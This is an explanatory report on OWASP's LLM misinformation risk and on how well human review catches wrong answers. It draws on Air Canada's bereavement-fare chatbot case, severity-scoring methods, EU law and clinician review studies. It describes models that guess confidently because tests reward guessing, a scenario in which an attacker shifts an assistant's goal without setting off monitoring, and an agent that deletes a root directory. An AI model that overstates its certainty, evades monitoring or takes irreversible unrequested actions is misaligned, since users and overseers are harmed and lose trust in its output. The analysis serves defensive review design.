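# Misinformation in LLM applications: OWASP's risk entry and human review of high-severity answers

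## What OWASP means by misinformation, and what it recommends

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce text, code or instructions to other software. Companies build LLMs into customer-service chatbots, drafting tools for doctors and lawyers, coding assistants, and agents (systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools). An LLM can state something false as fluently and confidently as something true. Security specialists call such output misinformation when it looks credible enough for a person or another program to act on it, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

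The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists misinformation among the ten main risks of LLM applications. One of the remedies it recommends is human oversight, especially for critical or sensitive information. In practice, this means human review, in which a person approves, corrects or rejects a model's answer before it takes effect. How much protection this gives depends on who decides which answers are critical, how many errors the reviewers notice, and what they do when more answers arrive than they can read.

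### The list and its makers

OWASP writes its top ten lists to help developers, data scientists and security professionals set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The lists have no legal force. Hundreds of people contributed to the current edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) posted on August 3, 2026. An SC Media article produced with the OWASP project lists prompt injection first, meaning input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Disclosure of sensitive information is second. Excessive agency, where a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, is third. Supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption follow. Misinformation is seventh, ahead of hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses,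 and improper output handling.

Some of the people behind the list also work for firms that sell security products. Steve Wilson, who founded it and led the project with Rock Lambros, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, advises readers to keep both roles in mind. Security vendors also sponsor the wider project. These ties are a reason to ask what evidence supports each control, though they don't make the advice wrong.

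### From the trusting user to the wrong action

OWASP first listed the problem in 2023, in ninth place, as *LLM09: Overreliance*. The entry describes a model producing an error and harm following when "people or systems trust this information without oversight or confirmation". That wording already covered software as well as readers, but most of its examples involved people, such as a newsroom that leans on an LLM for its articles or developers who accept insecure code because the assistant suggested it.

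OWASP listed eight preventive measures in that edition. It first told organisations to monitor and review outputs regularly, then recommended self-consistency, a software technique that compares several responses to the same prompt and filters out the ones that disagree. This can catch errors the model makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time. OWASP also advised cross-checking against trusted external sources, automatic validation against known facts, and splitting complex tasks into smaller ones. It did not say who should review the outputs, or whether they should do so before an answer takes effect.

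In the next edition, OWASP changed the heading of the ninth entry from overreliance to misinformation. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines the risk as false or misleading information that appears credible, and treats overreliance as a related issue that makes the damage worse. OWASP names hallucination, in which a model presents false or unsupported content as fact, as a major cause. It also lists biases in the training data and incomplete information as causes.

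Three of the OWASP entry's four examples have become standard references: Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed travellers; the fictitious legal cases that ChatGPT produced and that ended up in court; and coding assistants that suggest insecure or non-existent software libraries. The other example gets less attention and is harder to review. Chatbots have suggested that settled health questions were uncertain, which led users to believe that experts were still debating unsupported treatments. A reviewer who checked such an answer sentence by sentence might find no false fact in it.

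OWASP also described a case with no attacker. A company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. The case is unusual for a security list, because firewalls and access controls don't prevent harm from a system that works as built but gives wrong answers.

The 2025 edition again has eight controls, and they act at different points:

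- Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches relevant documents from a trusted database and gives them to the model along with the question, is meant to make errors rarer in the first place. So is fine-tuning, which means further training.
- Automatic validation, secure coding practices, and cross-verification with human oversight all come after the model has answered, and can stop an error from doing harm.
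- Risk communication, interface design and training aim at the user, who has to do the doubting.

OWASP tells organisations to set up human oversight and fact-checking, "especially for critical or sensitive information", and to train reviewers not to over-rely on AI content themselves. It does not define what counts as critical, how many answers one reviewer can handle, or what share of errors a reviewer should catch, so an organisation could comply with only a cursory review of each answer. It also offers no evidence that trained reviewers do better than untrained ones.

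In August 2026 misinformation rose to seventh on OWASP's list. Infosecurity Magazine reports a wider definition, which covers output that is wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, and believable enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The main change is the inclusion of workflows and agents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary that quotes the OWASP document in several places, describes the 2025 framing as mostly about users trusting fluent text too much. It calls that framing too narrow now that model output triggers tools, authorises actions and coordinates other agents. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

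In a modest example from Invicti, a coding assistant files tickets for anything that looks broken. It reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it. No one was especially credulous, and the engineer checked the report as OWASP would want, so the harm was the time spent checking.

*Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide by the training company SecureFlag, describes a less visible form of misinformation, in which the model has a false belief about the current state of a record. For example, a customer tells a support agent that a parcel never arrived, the model treats this as fact, and a later step in the workflow issues the refund without anyone reading a false statement. The guide recommends that the software check the record in an authoritative source before it issues a refund, deletes anything or changes a permission,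 regardless of what was said in the conversation. *Artificial Intelligence Overreliance*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, also lists automated workflows among the settings where overreliance matters more, and warns that people may assume the AI has checked something when it has not.

Infosecurity Magazine highlights two of the 2026 recommendations, which are to ground outputs in authoritative, current sources and to verify claims before acting on them. Software can do much of both. OWASP's guidance on agents still relies on human approval for some actions, but that approval now has to fit into a chain of software steps that may finish before anyone has looked at them.

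### How misinformation rose to seventh place

Earlier rankings relied only on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project added 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, Cyber Security News reports. About 86 per cent of them (6,639) had enough detail to classify. The votes still counted for roughly three quarters of the ranking, and the incidents counted for the rest.

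Misinformation produced the widest gap between practitioners' votes and the incident record. According to Invicti, practitioners put it near the bottom and the incident record put it near the top. The votes carry 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. If, hypothetically, voters ranked a risk ninth, the incidents ranked it first, and the project took a weighted average of the ranks, the result would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, only two points from the voters' ranking. Invicti thinks misinformation's actual rise of two places is "probably still conservative".

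Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says the gap exists because the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has already caused harm. Invicti adds that many teams still judge the risk by how people used LLMs a few years ago, when a wrong answer usually went no further than a chat window. Another possible reason is that the voters work in security and may see a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy as outside their responsibilities.

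Prompt injection shows the opposite pattern. It would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone, but OWASP kept it first, reading the low count as a sign that teams defend hard against it. That reading is reasonable, but the counts alone can't confirm it, nor can they confirm that misinformation's high count is a sign of neglected danger. Misinformation might rank high partly because its failures are easy to see. A judge who finds an invented citation writes about it in a public ruling, while a company that suffers a prompt injection attack may not disclose it.

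A more basic limit for judging human review is that the record contains failures but no total of answers given, so it yields no error rate. An answer that a reviewer corrected in time normally leaves no public incident, and neither does a wrong answer that nobody noticed. Counting incidents also gives a wasted afternoon the same weight as a dangerous dose. Vulnerability databases catalogue software flaws, so misinformation cases probably come mostly from the harm repositories, and a different balance between the two kinds of source could have changed misinformation's rank. The 2026 data are decent evidence that misinformation is common and that practitioners underrate it, but they are no evidence either way on whether reviewers catch it.

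### Why models state false things

OWASP attributes hallucination to models filling gaps in their training data with statistical patterns, without real understanding. This explains the false content, but not why the models don't answer "I don't know" instead.

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations arise partly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the text it sees. With enough text, a model learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns. But an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date appears in the training text once or never, the model has little to go on except what birthdays generally look like.

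The other cause is the tests developers use to compare and tune models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains has no chance. Wrong guesses aren't penalized, so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that guess.

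Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring so that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the test. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when q is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing improves a model's expected score only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

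The usual scoring leads models to present guesses just as they present knowledge, so a reviewer can't tell from an answer's tone which parts to check. Wrong answers also have causes other than guessing. Infosecurity Magazine lists ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes in the 2026 edition. A model may also quote an out-of-date policy document perfectly, and a reviewer who checks the answer against the same document will approve it.

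### What a review control consists of

Two human tendencies make human review less effective. Overreliance is trusting model output without checking it, as when a lawyer never looks up a citation. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, as when a doctor sees that the chart contradicts the software's advice and follows the advice anyway. A rule that forces people to open the source addresses overreliance but may not reduce automation bias.

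Four parts have to work before a person can stop a wrong answer. A triage rule decides which answers go to a reviewer. It may be a list of topics, a keyword filter or another model, and it should respond to severity, meaning how much harm a wrong answer would do if someone acted on it. Severity is separate from the chance that the answer is wrong, so a chatbot that is nearly always right about drug doses may still need review on that topic. The answers then wait in a queue, which has to move fast enough for the application to be useful. The reviewer needs time, knowledge and access to an independent source. The reviewer also needs the power to stop an answer before the user sees it, because reading transcripts afterward can find errors but not prevent them.

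A short formula connects these parts. Let N be the number of answers and p the share that contain a serious error, meaning a wrong answer of high severity. Let r be the triage recall, the share of serious errors that the triage rule sends to a reviewer, and d the detection rate, the share of those that the reviewer catches. If every catch stops the answer, then

serious errors that get through = N × p × (1 − r × d)

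If p is 1 per cent, r is 0.8 and d is 0.6, then 10,000 answers contain 100 serious errors. The triage rule sends 80 of them to a reviewer, who catches 48 and approves 32. The other 20 are never reviewed. In all, 52 errors get through, even though the rule flags most of the errors and the reviewer catches most of those flagged.

The next table keeps the same 100 serious errors and changes the two rates. All the figures are illustrative.

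| Triage recall (r) | Detection rate (d) | Reach a reviewer | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 80 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If the triage rule misses 20, those 20 get through even with a perfect reviewer. Sending everything to review would raise r to 1 and, according to the formula, lower the figure from 52 to 40. However, the formula treats r and d as independent, and in a real office they are not.

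Suppose the original rule sent 2,000 of the 10,000 answers to review and the staff had 100 hours to read them. They would have three minutes per answer, with one serious error in every 25 answers. If all 10,000 went to the same staff, they would have 36 seconds per answer, with one serious error in every 100. If this lowered the detection rate below 0.48, more serious errors would get through than before. At a rate of 0.4, 60 would get through. Reviewing everything would then make the application less safe and also delay every answer.

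Controls that act before review change p instead. If retrieval or an automatic check removed half of the serious errors, and r and d stayed the same, 26 would get through rather than 52. But r and d might change, because the errors that an automatic check misses are likely to be hard for a person to see too.

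## Air Canada's chatbot and the rating of severity

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) quotes the chatbot's reply from Moffatt's screenshot. The chatbot told him that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

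The chatbot's answer was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought a one-way ticket for $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars), then a return ticket for $845.38 five days later. Moffatt had also telephoned the airline on the first day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The evidence does not show that the employee said anything about applying afterwards.

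Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and Christopher Rivers decided it in February 2024.

The airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that the correct rule was available on its website. It relied on terms in its tariff but didn't supply a copy. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and held the company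 responsible for everything on it.

The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. Rivers considered the reliance reasonable, seeing no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not, or should have to check one against the other. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not say what would have been enough, so the decision leaves open whether a human reviewer would have satisfied the duty.

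Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88, because the decision contains two arithmetic errors that each cost Moffatt $10. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but the decision has $1,630.36. The outbound flight at the reduced rate, with taxes and charges, comes to $464.23, but the decision has $474.23. Moffatt's own submission had used the right total for the tickets, and Rivers replaced the resulting figure with a wrong one. The sum is trivial, but it shows how a human check can fail even when a careful person works from a clear document, and the error shows only when somebody adds up the numbers again.

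Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step, because earlier law had dealt mainly with liability for pre-programmed tools. The chatbot may also have been pre-programmed. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OWASP treats the case as a standard example of LLM misinformation. Whether the chatbot used an LLM hardly matters for judging severity, because a customer loses the same amount of money whether a model invented the rule or an employee typed it in wrongly.

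### Whether a triage rule would have flagged the reply

If Air Canada had sent some of its chatbot's answers to a person for review before customers saw them, a typical list of sensitive topics would not have flagged a question about fare rules. Such a list might include medical advice, legal threats and payment details. A keyword filter might have detected the word "death", but it would more likely have triggered condolences than a check of the deadline. A rule based on the amount of money at stake would have required information about which tickets Moffatt was going to buy.

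A rule that held back every statement about refunds for human review would have stopped the chatbot's reply to Moffatt. It would also have held back many correct answers, and the delay could have mattered to Moffatt, who was flying the next day. The reviewer would then have had to open the linked page to find the error, because the reply was polite, specific and plausible. Software could have compared the reply with that page at much lower cost, if someone had built it to do so.

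So the outcome depends almost entirely on how the company would have rated the harm from a wrong refund rule. Several established rating methods give quite different results for this reply.

### Scoring the reply with OWASP's risk method

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology is a general method for rating security flaws and predates the LLM lists. In principle it multiplies likelihood by impact, but in practice the assessor scores sixteen factors. Eight concern likelihood, of which four describe the attacker (the "threat agent") and four describe the vulnerability. The other eight concern impact, four technical and four business. Each factor has a few options with scores between 0 and 9. The assessor averages the scores in each group and rates an average below 3 as low, from 3 to below 6 as medium, and 6 or above as high. A small matrix then combines likelihood and impact into an overall severity.

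OWASP uses "severity" for likelihood and impact combined, while a triage rule requires a rating of the harm alone. The method is also hard to apply here because nobody attacked Air Canada. To use it, the assessor has to treat the grieving customer as the threat agent and the ticket purchase as the exploit.

The scores below use OWASP's listed options and rely only on what the airline could have known on the day. Where no option fits, the score is the lowest available. The last column marks scores that another assessor could reasonably dispute.

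| Factor | Score | Reason | Judgement call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 1 | The customer needs no technical skills | Yes |
| Motive | 4 | Possible reward: a cheaper fare | Yes |
| Opportunity | 9 | No special access needed | No |
| Size of group | 9 | Anyone on the internet | No |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | Easy, if others who asked got the same reply | Yes |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | Easy: the customer buys a ticket | No |
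| Awareness | 1 | The customer does not know the reply is wrong | Yes |
| Intrusion detection | 8 | Assumes that the airline logged chats but did not review them | Yes |
| **Likelihood, average** | **5.5** | **Medium** | |
| Loss of confidentiality | 2 | Lowest option; nothing leaked | No |
| Loss of integrity | 3 | One reply, wrong on the point that mattered | Yes |
| Loss of availability | 1 | Lowest option; the service kept running | No |
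| Loss of accountability | 1 | The reply is traceable to the airline | Yes |
| **Technical impact, average** | **1.75** | **Low** | |
| Financial damage | 1 | Less than the cost of a fix | Yes |
| Reputation damage | 1 | Minimal, as it would have looked that day | Yes |
| Non-compliance | 2 | Minor violation | Yes |
| Privacy violation | 3 | Lowest option; no personal data leaked | No |
| **Business impact, average** | **1.75** | **Low** | |

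OWASP prefers business impact to technical impact when the assessor has good information about the business. Here both are low, so with medium likelihood the overall severity is Low. A triage rule based on this method would have let the reply through without human review.

Ten of the sixteen scores are judgement calls, and a few of them matter a lot. The method scores skilled attackers as more dangerous, so a low skill level lowers the likelihood score. For an accident this is backwards, because an error that needs no skill to trigger will reach more people. Awareness has the same problem. The method gives a low score when attackers don't know about a flaw, but Moffatt lost money through not knowing about it. An assessor who reversed both factors and scored them 9 would get an average likelihood score of 7.5, which is high, and the overall severity would rise to Medium.

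Hindsight also changes the impact score. The case became known around the world, so an assessor today might give 9 for reputation and 7 for a high-profile violation. Business impact would then average 5.0, or medium. The overall severity would be Medium with the original likelihood and High with the revised one. Reasonable people applying the same method to the same paragraph of text could therefore rate the severity Low, Medium or High.

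OWASP opens the method's page with a disclaimer about years of debate over how the method treats skill. It says it will accept no more edits to that factor and points readers to "more mature" alternatives.

A more serious problem for this purpose is that none of the sixteen factors measures harm to the customer, and the financial damage factor covers the company's losses. OWASP encourages organisations to add their own factors, such as loss of human life for a military application. But averaging can dilute a high score on a new factor. If a chatbot reply could kill someone, it might score 9 on a new factor for harm to the user while the other business scores stayed at 1, 1, 2 and 3. The average would be 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2, so a potentially fatal answer would be rated as medium impact. OWASP also permits weights, but the new factor would have to count almost six times as much as each of the others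 to bring the average to 6. It would be simpler to let the highest single score set the rating, at least for harm to people.

### What the newer scoring system adds

OWASP also publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which is written for agents. Its main idea is that the same technical flaw does more damage in a system that can act on its own. OWASP released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

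OWASP starts from a score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard scale from 0 to 10. CVSS rates, among other things, how hard an attack is and how far it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). They are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The sum of the ten, F, determines how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 the system adds:

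uplift = (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

T reflects how far attackers have developed the exploit, from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for an exploit in active use, with a default of 0.97. M ranges from 1 for weak or no existing protections down to 0.67 for strong ones. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, which is close to misinformation, an attacker uses a series of prompts to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate results without setting off any monitoring. CVSS rates the flaw at only 2.1 because the technical damage is small. The ten features add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the final score is 7.1, or high. This is a clear improvement on CVSS alone, which would have classed the flaw as minor data corruption. OWASP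 concludes that when the uplift exceeds the original score, the organisation should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or add human oversight, because patching the technical flaw will barely help.

The system still can't rate a single answer, because its ten features describe the application and stay the same whatever the user asks. For illustration, suppose Air Canada's chatbot starts with the 2.1 from the example above and gets 0.5 each for natural language, unpredictability, opacity and memory within a session, and 0 for the rest. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 1.53 and the score is 3.6, or low. Those features would be the same for a correct reply about baggage and a wrong one about a nut allergy. Only the CVSS part of the score could differ between the replies, and scoring that part requires an attack to describe.

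AIVSS also credits human review a little generously. An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a human always approves its actions. In the example, this would lower F from 6.5 to 6.0 and the final score from 7.1 to 6.7, changing the rating from high to medium, even if the human approved everything unread. The M value is stricter, since an organisation can claim the full reduction only for protections that it has validated and can consistently enforce. OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as a provisional figure, agreed by its contributors but not yet tested in real deployments.

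These scores also don't give reviewers a useful order in which to check answers. Of the ten worked examples, seven are rated critical and three high, all assuming weak or no protection. OWASP recommends using the scores, together with qualitative judgement, to help a committee sort whole systems into high, moderate and low risk before release and decide which need human approval. That is sensible, but another rule is needed to choose which individual answers to review.

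### Rating by category of use

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what people use it for, rather than by scoring its answers. Annex III lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI can also be classified as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

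Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* notes that human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk label. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also does not set a share of errors that the overseer should catch.

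The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

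Several other provisions in the same regulation affect how much oversight there will be:

- If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can go on supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly.
- For AI in regulated products, the Commission can limit specific requirements, Article 14 among them, where the product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection.
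- Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. This is a weaker basis for expecting trained reviewers.

Fare advice is not on the high-risk list, so this approach would not have flagged the chatbot's reply to Moffatt for review, even under EU law and after 2027. In the formula for errors that get through, a category rule tends to set triage recall at 1 for listed uses and 0 for all others, if the organisation reviews every answer in a listed use. A recruitment system's message about parking falls into the same category as its rejection of a candidate.

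The approach lets a company settle the category before launch and lets an outsider check it, without anyone having to score thousands of replies. A provider can still argue that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment beforehand, and authorities can ask to see it.

### Rating by whether the action can be undone

A fourth approach is to ask whether anyone can put things right after someone acts on a wrong answer. If a support agent drafts the wrong refund, someone can correct it before the money is sent, but no one can restore a customer's file once an agent has deleted the only copy. AIVSS includes a scenario in which an agent misreads an instruction to clear a cache as one to delete the root directory, and there is no confirmation step to stop it. The command's wording looks harmless, so the danger is apparent only from the consequence.

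This test needs no scale from 0 to 9, and a developer can apply it to each action an application can take. It is harder to apply to advice. Air Canada could have undone the financial harm at any point by paying Moffatt the difference, which suggests low severity. But Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and no refund can undo the trip. The airline also declined to pay until a tribunal ordered it to, fifteen months after the first application, and for the customer, an action that a company could reverse but doesn't is much the same as an irreversible one.

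Suppose the chatbot had made the opposite error and told a traveller that no reduced fares existed. The traveller can't afford the full price and misses the funeral. That loss is permanent, but the case would never reach a tribunal because there is no purchase to refund or dispute. Under a reversibility rule based only on transactions, the error would be rated harmless.

To be useful, the test has to specify who could reverse the action, at what cost and by what deadline, and how likely anyone is to notice in time. In Moffatt's case, the deadline was departure on November 12, because the airline could have explained the real procedure until then.

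OWASP's AIVSS team is also working on decision trees, in which an assessor answers questions to reach a recommended response instead of a number. A question about reversibility would fit well near the top. A developer could send every irreversible action to a person and use a score only to rank the rest.

### Why confidence is a poor guide to severity

Many applications could get a number far more easily by asking the model how sure it is, but that number would only estimate how likely the answer is to be right. It wouldn't measure the consequences of a wrong answer.

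Let q be the probability that an answer is correct and H the harm if someone acts on a wrong one. The expected harm is (1 − q) × H. The figures below are invented, with all harm in dollars to keep the comparison simple.

| Answer | q | H | Expected harm | Sent to review if q is below 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum opening hours | 0.70 | $20 | $6 | Yes |
| Refund deadline | 0.97 | $650 | $19.50 | No |
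| Dose of a dangerous drug | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | No |

The confidence rule sends the least important answer to human review and releases the other two. Lowering the threshold would send even fewer answers to review. Raising it to 0.995 would include the drug dose, but also nearly everything else the application produces.

This happens even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, so that answers marked 99 per cent are right 99 times in 100. Among 10,000 such answers, 100 are wrong, and a rule with a threshold of 0.9 sends none of them to a person, so triage recall for that group is zero. With real models, more of these answers are wrong if the models overstate their confidence, as tests that reward guessing encourage them to do.

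A confident, serious error therefore gets past the triage rule because its confidence score is high, and past the user because its wording is firm. The part of the chatbot's reply that Rivers quotes expressed no doubt.

Confidence can still help once something other than the model's confidence has established the severity rating, H. Within a queue of answers about drug doses, it makes sense to read the least certain ones first. An organisation could also send an answer to review whenever (1 − q) × H exceeds the cost of a reviewer's time.

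### How consistently people and models assign severity

Under OWASP's older method, organisations should tune the scores until they match the ratings of a team of experts. This assumes that the experts agree, but OWASP gives no figure for how often they do. The scoring above of the chatbot's reply to Moffatt shows how far apart two defensible ratings can be.

AIVSS was meant to be more precise, but its 2026 document is inconsistent in how it scores self-modification. Under its scoring guide, a system that can update only its own prompts or configuration gets 0.5, while one that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, gets 1. In the example of the manipulated assistant, OWASP gives a 1 because the assistant "updates its own goal state". A second assessor using the same guide could well choose 0.5. That half-point difference on one of ten factors would lower the total from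 7.1 to 6.7 and move the finding from high to medium, and OWASP tells organisations to act on differences between bands.

OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores across findings, because the step from 5 to 6 is not the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. This objection is right, and it applies to the older method too, which consists entirely of averages. It is also hard to reconcile with how AIVSS itself adds up ten ratings on a three-point scale.

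Anyone measuring agreement on severity has to allow for the fact that most answers are harmless. Suppose that two people each rate 1,000 answers, each marks 50 as severe, and they have only 20 of those in common. They disagree on 60 answers and agree on 940, or 94 per cent, which sounds excellent. But if each had picked 50 at random they would have agreed on about 90.5 per cent anyway. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

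(0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. So the two raters agree only weakly on severity, and each would miss 30 of the 50 answers that the other considers severe.

This disagreement between raters limits any LLM used as a severity classifier. If the model learned to copy the first rater perfectly, its triage recall would be 0.4 when judged by the second. Improving the model would not help until the raters agreed on what severe means. Overall accuracy is even less informative. In the same example, a classifier that labels everything harmless would match either rater 95 per cent of the time and send no serious errors to human review.

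A classifier can also make the same mistake as the answer it checks. If its model has wrongly learned that Air Canada pays refunds after travel, it will rate a reply that says so as low severity. It is better to instruct the model to assume that the answer is false and describe what would happen to a person who acted on it. This separates severity from correctness, although the model may still have too little information about the person. A wrong deadline that only annoys a business traveller could leave someone else unable to afford a trip to a funeral.

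The most direct test is for people to read a random sample of the answers that the classifier did not flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the triage rule left 8,000 unflagged, and 20 of those, or one in 400, contained serious errors. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to read about 1,200 answers. At three minutes each, that would take 60 of the 100 hours the staff had in total. Most organisations will be tempted to read only fifty and conclude that the rule works when they find no errors, but a sample that small would probably contain none anyway.

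### Small harms that repeat

So far, the chatbot's reply to Moffatt has been rated only as a single event. But a chatbot that gives one customer a wrong deadline may give it to everyone who asks. The decision does not record how many other travellers got the same answer. In February 2023, almost three months after Moffatt's question, the airline was still only noting the problem for a future update.

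Suppose 500 travellers had received the reply and each had lost $650.88, for a total of $325,440. Even correctly applied, a triage rule that sent answers to a person only when the possible loss exceeded $1,000 would have released all 500 replies. Complaints might not have revealed the pattern either, because many people would have given up sooner than Moffatt, who kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months and then went to a tribunal for $812.02.

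OWASP's risk method offers very little help in accounting for how many people an error affects. Of its eight impact factors, only privacy violation rises with the number of people affected, from one individual to millions. Its advice on costs can also mislead. OWASP observes that spending $100,000 to prevent $2,000 of fraud a year is usually a bad investment. A manager who looked at one bereavement claim would reach the same view about fixing the chatbot, but the same reasoning favours the fix if there are 500 claims.

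The remedy is to rate the claim instead of the answer. Software can group replies that make the same statement about the same policy, and the group's severity is the harm to one person multiplied by the number of people likely to act on the statement. Grouping also saves reviewers time. Reading 500 replies at three minutes each takes 25 hours, but checking the one refund deadline they all state against the airline's policy takes a few minutes.

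Scripted replies are easy to group, but an LLM may phrase the same false deadline in 500 different ways, so the software has to match replies by meaning, or at least track which policy document each one drew on. Grouping won't work where the model generates a different false fee or deadline for each customer. Those errors share no statement to check and each is too small to flag, so an organisation will find them only by sampling answers at random or by automatically checking every figure against its own records.

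## Doctors who check drafted replies and diagnostic advice

When a hospital uses an LLM to draft replies to patients, a clinician has to open each draft before it can go out, so severity ratings aren't needed to choose which answers get reviewed. Triage recall is therefore 1 by design, and the patient's protection depends on the detection rate, d. The most direct measurements of d come from medicine, where researchers have given physicians text or advice with known errors and counted how many they caught.

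### From a patient's message to a reply

Patients write to their doctors through portals, secure websites connected to their medical records. The volume of messages has grown over the past decade, and drafting replies was one of the first ways hospitals used LLMs in record systems. Epic, a large supplier of these systems, built OpenAI's models into its messaging. The model drafts a reply to the patient's message, and the clinician can send the draft unchanged, edit it, or write a new reply.

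Many health professionals ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. At one large New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4 per cent of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered, so it gave staff more to read. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, in which AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and contained inaccurate details.

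In the live pilots that *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers, clinicians who used a draft nearly always edited it. These edits don't show that they checked the draft closely, because a clinician could shorten the greeting and still miss a wrong dose.

### Harm ratings and the pull of the draft

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test in Boston of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4 wrote 100 short cases in which cancer patients asked about a symptom. An oncologist corrected the cases, and GPT-4 then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their own words. They then edited drafts until they considered them fit to send, and rated the harm the unedited drafts could do.

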